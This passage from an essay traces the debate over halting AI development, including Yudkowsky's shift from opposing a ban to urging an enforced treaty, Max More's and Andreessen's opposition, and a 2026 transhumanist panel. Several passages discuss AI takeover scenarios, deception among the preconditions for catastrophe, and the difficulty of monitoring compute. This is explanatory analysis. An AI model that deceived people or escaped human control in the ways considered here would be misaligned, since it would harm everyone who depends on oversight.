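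She took three of the reasons from the blogger Scott Alexander: slowing American companies might let other countries take the lead, worldwide coordination is very hard, and campaigning against AI companies would alienate friends inside them who could help with safety. Other people told her the effort was futile or would take an absurd amount of persuasion. Some thought that fast progress was safer, that AI would reduce other existential risks, or that regulators were too ignorant to do any good.

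Most of these arguments resemble Yudkowsky's from 2001, and none appeals to an inventor's right to innovate. If the proactionary principle had been the real obstacle, somebody would probably have mentioned that right.

The motives give more support to the broad version of the explanation. Grace thought that people who love what technology has done for humanity find it painful to be "superficially on the side of Luddism". Some hoped that AI would arrive in time to save their own generation from ageing. Others found it uncomfortable to obstruct someone else's project, which can seem to need more justification than working on one's own. This discomfort is very like More's burden of proof, though the people who felt it may never have heard of his principle.

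Grace also suspected that people tend to treat any force above zero as unlimited. They dismiss a halt that can't last forever as no halt at all, and a rule that won't stop every dangerous project as worthless. Yudkowsky's argument that a ban fails as soon as one party defects is open to this criticism, because a ban that fails after twenty years still gives researchers twenty years to work.

She gives several examples of valuable technologies that people held back. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s, while strep A killed about 500,000 people a year. Countries have mostly avoided genetically altering babies, though they never explicitly agreed to. The examples are good evidence against the idea that every useful technology is developed without delay. They are weaker evidence about a technology that has to be stopped everywhere,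 since an occasional illegal vaccine trial wouldn't have mattered much.

Her best point is that the people who dismissed a treaty as hopeless had spent about fifteen years on another ambitious project, trying to design a perfectly benevolent superintelligence. If each plan had a 5 per cent chance of success, it would be odd to call one visionary and the other naive. Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that a single team is much easier to organise than the world, which is a reason to start with the team. But the team also had to solve a problem that nobody knew how to solve, so its chances may have been no better than the treaty's.

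Grace cautioned that she had seen the AI safety community through a "one-person window". Many of the people she talked to joined it long after 2001, so her essay is better evidence that the habit lasted than of how it began.

### Yudkowsky's reversal

Yudkowsky's later career allows a rough test of whether he had opposed a halt because he disliked restraint or because of his estimates. One would expect whichever was the reason to have changed before he changed his mind.

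| Year | His view of stopping general AI | His main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Impossible, and harmful to attempt | Careless projects would take the lead |
| 2008 | Stopping it needs everybody, slowing it needs most people | A single defector can defeat a ban |
| 2013 | Build a Friendly AI instead | Nobody else is dealing with the problem |
| 2022 | Nobody can simply decide not to build it | Chips are everywhere and the methods keep spreading |
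| 2023 | Stop all large training runs, worldwide and indefinitely | Safety may take decades and there is no second try |
| 2025 | A treaty, with military enforcement as a last resort | Developers don't understand the systems they train |

In October 2013 Yudkowsky explained his plans to three sceptics: Holden Karnofsky, who advised donors on where to give, and the researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) records the discussion. Yudkowsky said that civilisation wasn't handling the problem and that he didn't expect this to change, so MIRI's mission was "just go do it".

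His plan required somebody to design the machine for safety from the start. He had little hope of helping a project that had already built a powerful system from arbitrary parts, and said that making such a system safe might take another fifty years of research. He was content to use an image-recognition neural network as one component. Ordinary machine learning didn't worry him much at its existing level of power, but he said he would be much more worried if someone ran the same algorithms on a computer the size of the moon.

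In the following decade companies took roughly that path, using data centres to train ever larger neural networks. Nobody fully understood how the networks worked, but they became more capable as they grew. In 2020 the institute announced that its main line of research had largely failed. Both parts of the 2013 plan were in trouble before Yudkowsky called for a halt, because the leading projects weren't designing for safety from the start and his own team had no design to offer them.

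Yudkowsky still didn't call for a halt to AGI development in June 2022. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* he wrote that "we can't just 'decide not to build AGI'", because chips were everywhere and knowledge of the algorithms kept improving and spreading. This is nearly the same premise about cheap computing as in 2001.

Nine months later he published an article in *Time* responding to the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the open letter calling for a six-month pause. He thought six months was far too short, because making a superhuman machine safe could easily take half as long as the more than sixty years since AI was first proposed. He wanted governments to shut down the large clusters, track every advanced chip sold and cap the computing power anyone could use for training. They would lower the cap as training methods improved, which addresses his old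 worry that a ban gets harder to enforce as computing gets cheaper. He also wanted them to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre from the air.

He didn't say this was likely, and wrote that he and his partner would regard it as a miracle. But by the arithmetic he used in 2001, if going ahead carries a 95 per cent risk and a failed ban a 97 per cent risk, a ban is worth trying even if its chance of success is only about 2 per cent. He had opposed a ban in 2001 and now supported one by the same method, because his estimate of the danger had risen.

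This fits the explanation from estimates well, though a method that uses invented numbers can support almost any conclusion. It shows that he gave the same kind of reason both times, but not that the reason persuaded him.

One part of the reversal fits the broad version of the influence better. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that, according to friends, people outside the industry who first heard about extinction from AI said that maybe we should not build it. This gave him "a tiny flash of hope", and he thought it saner than anything he had heard in twenty years of talking to the industry. In 2001 he had expected public disapproval to take the form of panic and produce useless laws. Because he expected outsiders to behave like Luddites, he had little reason to ask them for help, and for two decades he mostly didn't.

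Yudkowsky didn't give up transhumanism when he reversed his position, since he and Soares want human enhancement to come before superintelligence. In their 2025 book, they propose that nobody be allowed to run more than eight of the best 2024 chips without international monitoring. That limit is about ten times the computing power that Hibbard wanted to regulate in 2003.

Yoshua Bengio is a useful comparison because he helped invent modern neural networks and had no history with the Extropians. He also signed the six-month letter. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he complained that companies were speeding up AI "at the expense of the precautionary principle". He added that he probably wouldn't have signed such a letter a year earlier, but an unexpected acceleration had changed his mind. So Bengio, who was comfortable with the precautionary principle, also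 waited until 2023. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike Yudkowsky, he hadn't spent twenty years warning that the machines might kill everyone. But it suggests that rapid progress in AI can explain much of Yudkowsky's timing as well.

### More and Andreessen since 2023

Max More kept his earlier position. He answered the campaign for a pause in a 2023 essay, *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity*, which David Wood, a British futurist who shares many of his hopes, criticized. In *The rise of AI*, Wood (2023) quotes More as writing that precautionary rules treat innovations as "guilty until proven innocent" and block them until somebody proves them safe. More was still attacking the extreme formulation of the precautionary principle, nineteen years after he first did so.

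Wood objected that More seemed to offer only a choice between stopping AI and hurrying towards its benefits, leaving out careful development. He also thought More treated regulation as if it had to forbid trial and error, when it could allow errors that do local harm and be strict only where the result might be global ruin. His third objection was to More's arithmetic.

More had borrowed a list from the writer Rohit Krishnan of eight conditions an AI must meet to cause a catastrophe: it must be really intelligent, have goals, be able to act in the world, be uncontrollable, be unique, have an alien morality, improve itself and deceive people. If each condition has an even chance of being met, multiplying the chances gives a risk of about 0.4 per cent. Wood replied that there are many separate routes to disaster, so their chances should add up. Four independent routes with a 5 per cent chance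 each give a total risk of about 19 per cent.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct if a disaster needs all eight conditions, but each probability must then be estimated assuming that the earlier conditions are true. For example, an intelligent machine with goals of its own is much more likely to deceive people than a randomly chosen program. If each conditional probability is 80 per cent, the product is about 17 per cent, close to Wood's kind of answer. Disaster also probably does not need all eight conditions, since several uncontrollable machines could be as dangerous as a single one.

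More replied to Wood three days later. He admitted he had been uneasy about multiplying, and said he had ended up listing obstacles to one particular scenario, in which AI kills everyone. He denied that he wanted the benefits as fast as possible without safety measures. His essay recommends holding the makers and users of AI liable for the harm they do, through product recalls, contract law and insurance, and he expected such measures to slow development compared with doing nothing. He opposed a central department of AI because he thought the companies it regulated would come to control it, and he cited the American agency that oversees nuclear power as an example of a harmful regulator.

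More's position has therefore changed little since 2004. Liability might well make companies more careful about accidents that people survive, and this could teach them something about worse ones, but liability cannot remedy extinction. He has continued to write about the subject in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, including the 2025 essays *Putting Brakes on the Singularity* and *The Non-Singular Singularity*.

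In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), the investor Marc Andreessen calls the precautionary principle "deeply immoral" and claims it was invented to prevent civilian nuclear power. In fact, the West German policy behind it grew out of worries about polluted air and seas. Andreessen also writes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them "is a form of murder".

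Andreessen counts only the harm from delay, which is one component of More's principle. He also names "existential risk" alongside the precautionary principle among the ideas that he says have demoralised society for sixty years. In 2002 the leading writer on existential risk was a transhumanist who wanted superintelligence early, but by 2023 Andreessen, a prominent opponent, could treat concern about existential risk and precaution as the same thing. The dispute over the two principles describes the debate about AI much better in 2023 than it did in 2001.

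### The panel of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, More, Yudkowsky, Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More argued about AI at an online event held by Humanity+, formerly the World Transhumanist Association. The reviewer, a committed transhumanist writing in Mindplex (*An extropian festival*, 2026), remembered all four from the Extropians list and thought they were still discussing the same issues.

Yudkowsky objected to any superintelligence whose makers can't see how it works, whatever kind of program it is. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), he said that developers had derailed his original idea of a clean design by going straight to "black-box" methods, and that watching this had made him more pessimistic even about transparent ones. He compared research on the inner workings of models to playing a game against an alien whose mind you can read but who is smarter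 than you and still improving. In 2013, he had similarly told Karnofsky and the others that he didn't know how to make a safe machine out of arbitrary parts.

More asked why many AIs, with different training and under different pressures, would all turn against people. He thought they might settle for good-enough results or compromise. Yudkowsky replied that an AI with a thousand goals, none of them friendly to us, will treat us much as an AI with one such goal would. More also doubted that language models would lead to superintelligence, arguing that they were running into limits and had produced nothing truly novel. That part of his case now looks much weaker, since AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics during 2026.

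More found the book by Yudkowsky and Soares compelling as a story but not as proof, which again raises the question of who bears the burden of proof. If opponents of superintelligence have to prove that it would be fatal, they will probably lose, because the only conclusive evidence would arrive too late. In 2001 Yudkowsky put a similar burden on Leitl. He now puts it on the people who want to build superintelligence, and thinks they would need very different technology before they had a case worth considering.

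Yet Yudkowsky told the panel that he and More had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences", and More's own argument from ageing partly supports this. At the present death rate, roughly 1.9 billion people would die during a thirty-year halt, a little under a quarter of the 8 billion alive. If a superintelligence would have saved all of them, and a halt would remove all danger from AI, then counting only deaths, the halt is worthwhile when the chance that AI kills everyone is above about 23 per cent. If a superintelligence would have saved only half of them, that threshold falls to about 12 per cent. More could use this calculation to oppose a halt and Yudkowsky to support one, because they disagree about the chance of extinction.

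The calculation leaves out More's other objection, that only a worldwide authoritarian regime could prevent people from building AI and that such a regime would itself be an existential threat. Yudkowsky described a more limited scenario in which the United States and China agree that nobody will build superintelligence, North Korea goes ahead anyway, and the two powers destroy its data centres with conventional bombs. He would call that a success if humanity survived.

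Sandberg took a position between them. He thought several imperfect layers of protection might be enough, although he accepted that they would fail eventually. He also thought treaties, including the long, dull ones, were more powerful than people assume. He worried that inspectors would find AI harder to monitor than uranium enrichment, because AI keeps getting smaller and more efficient while enrichment needs enormous plants.
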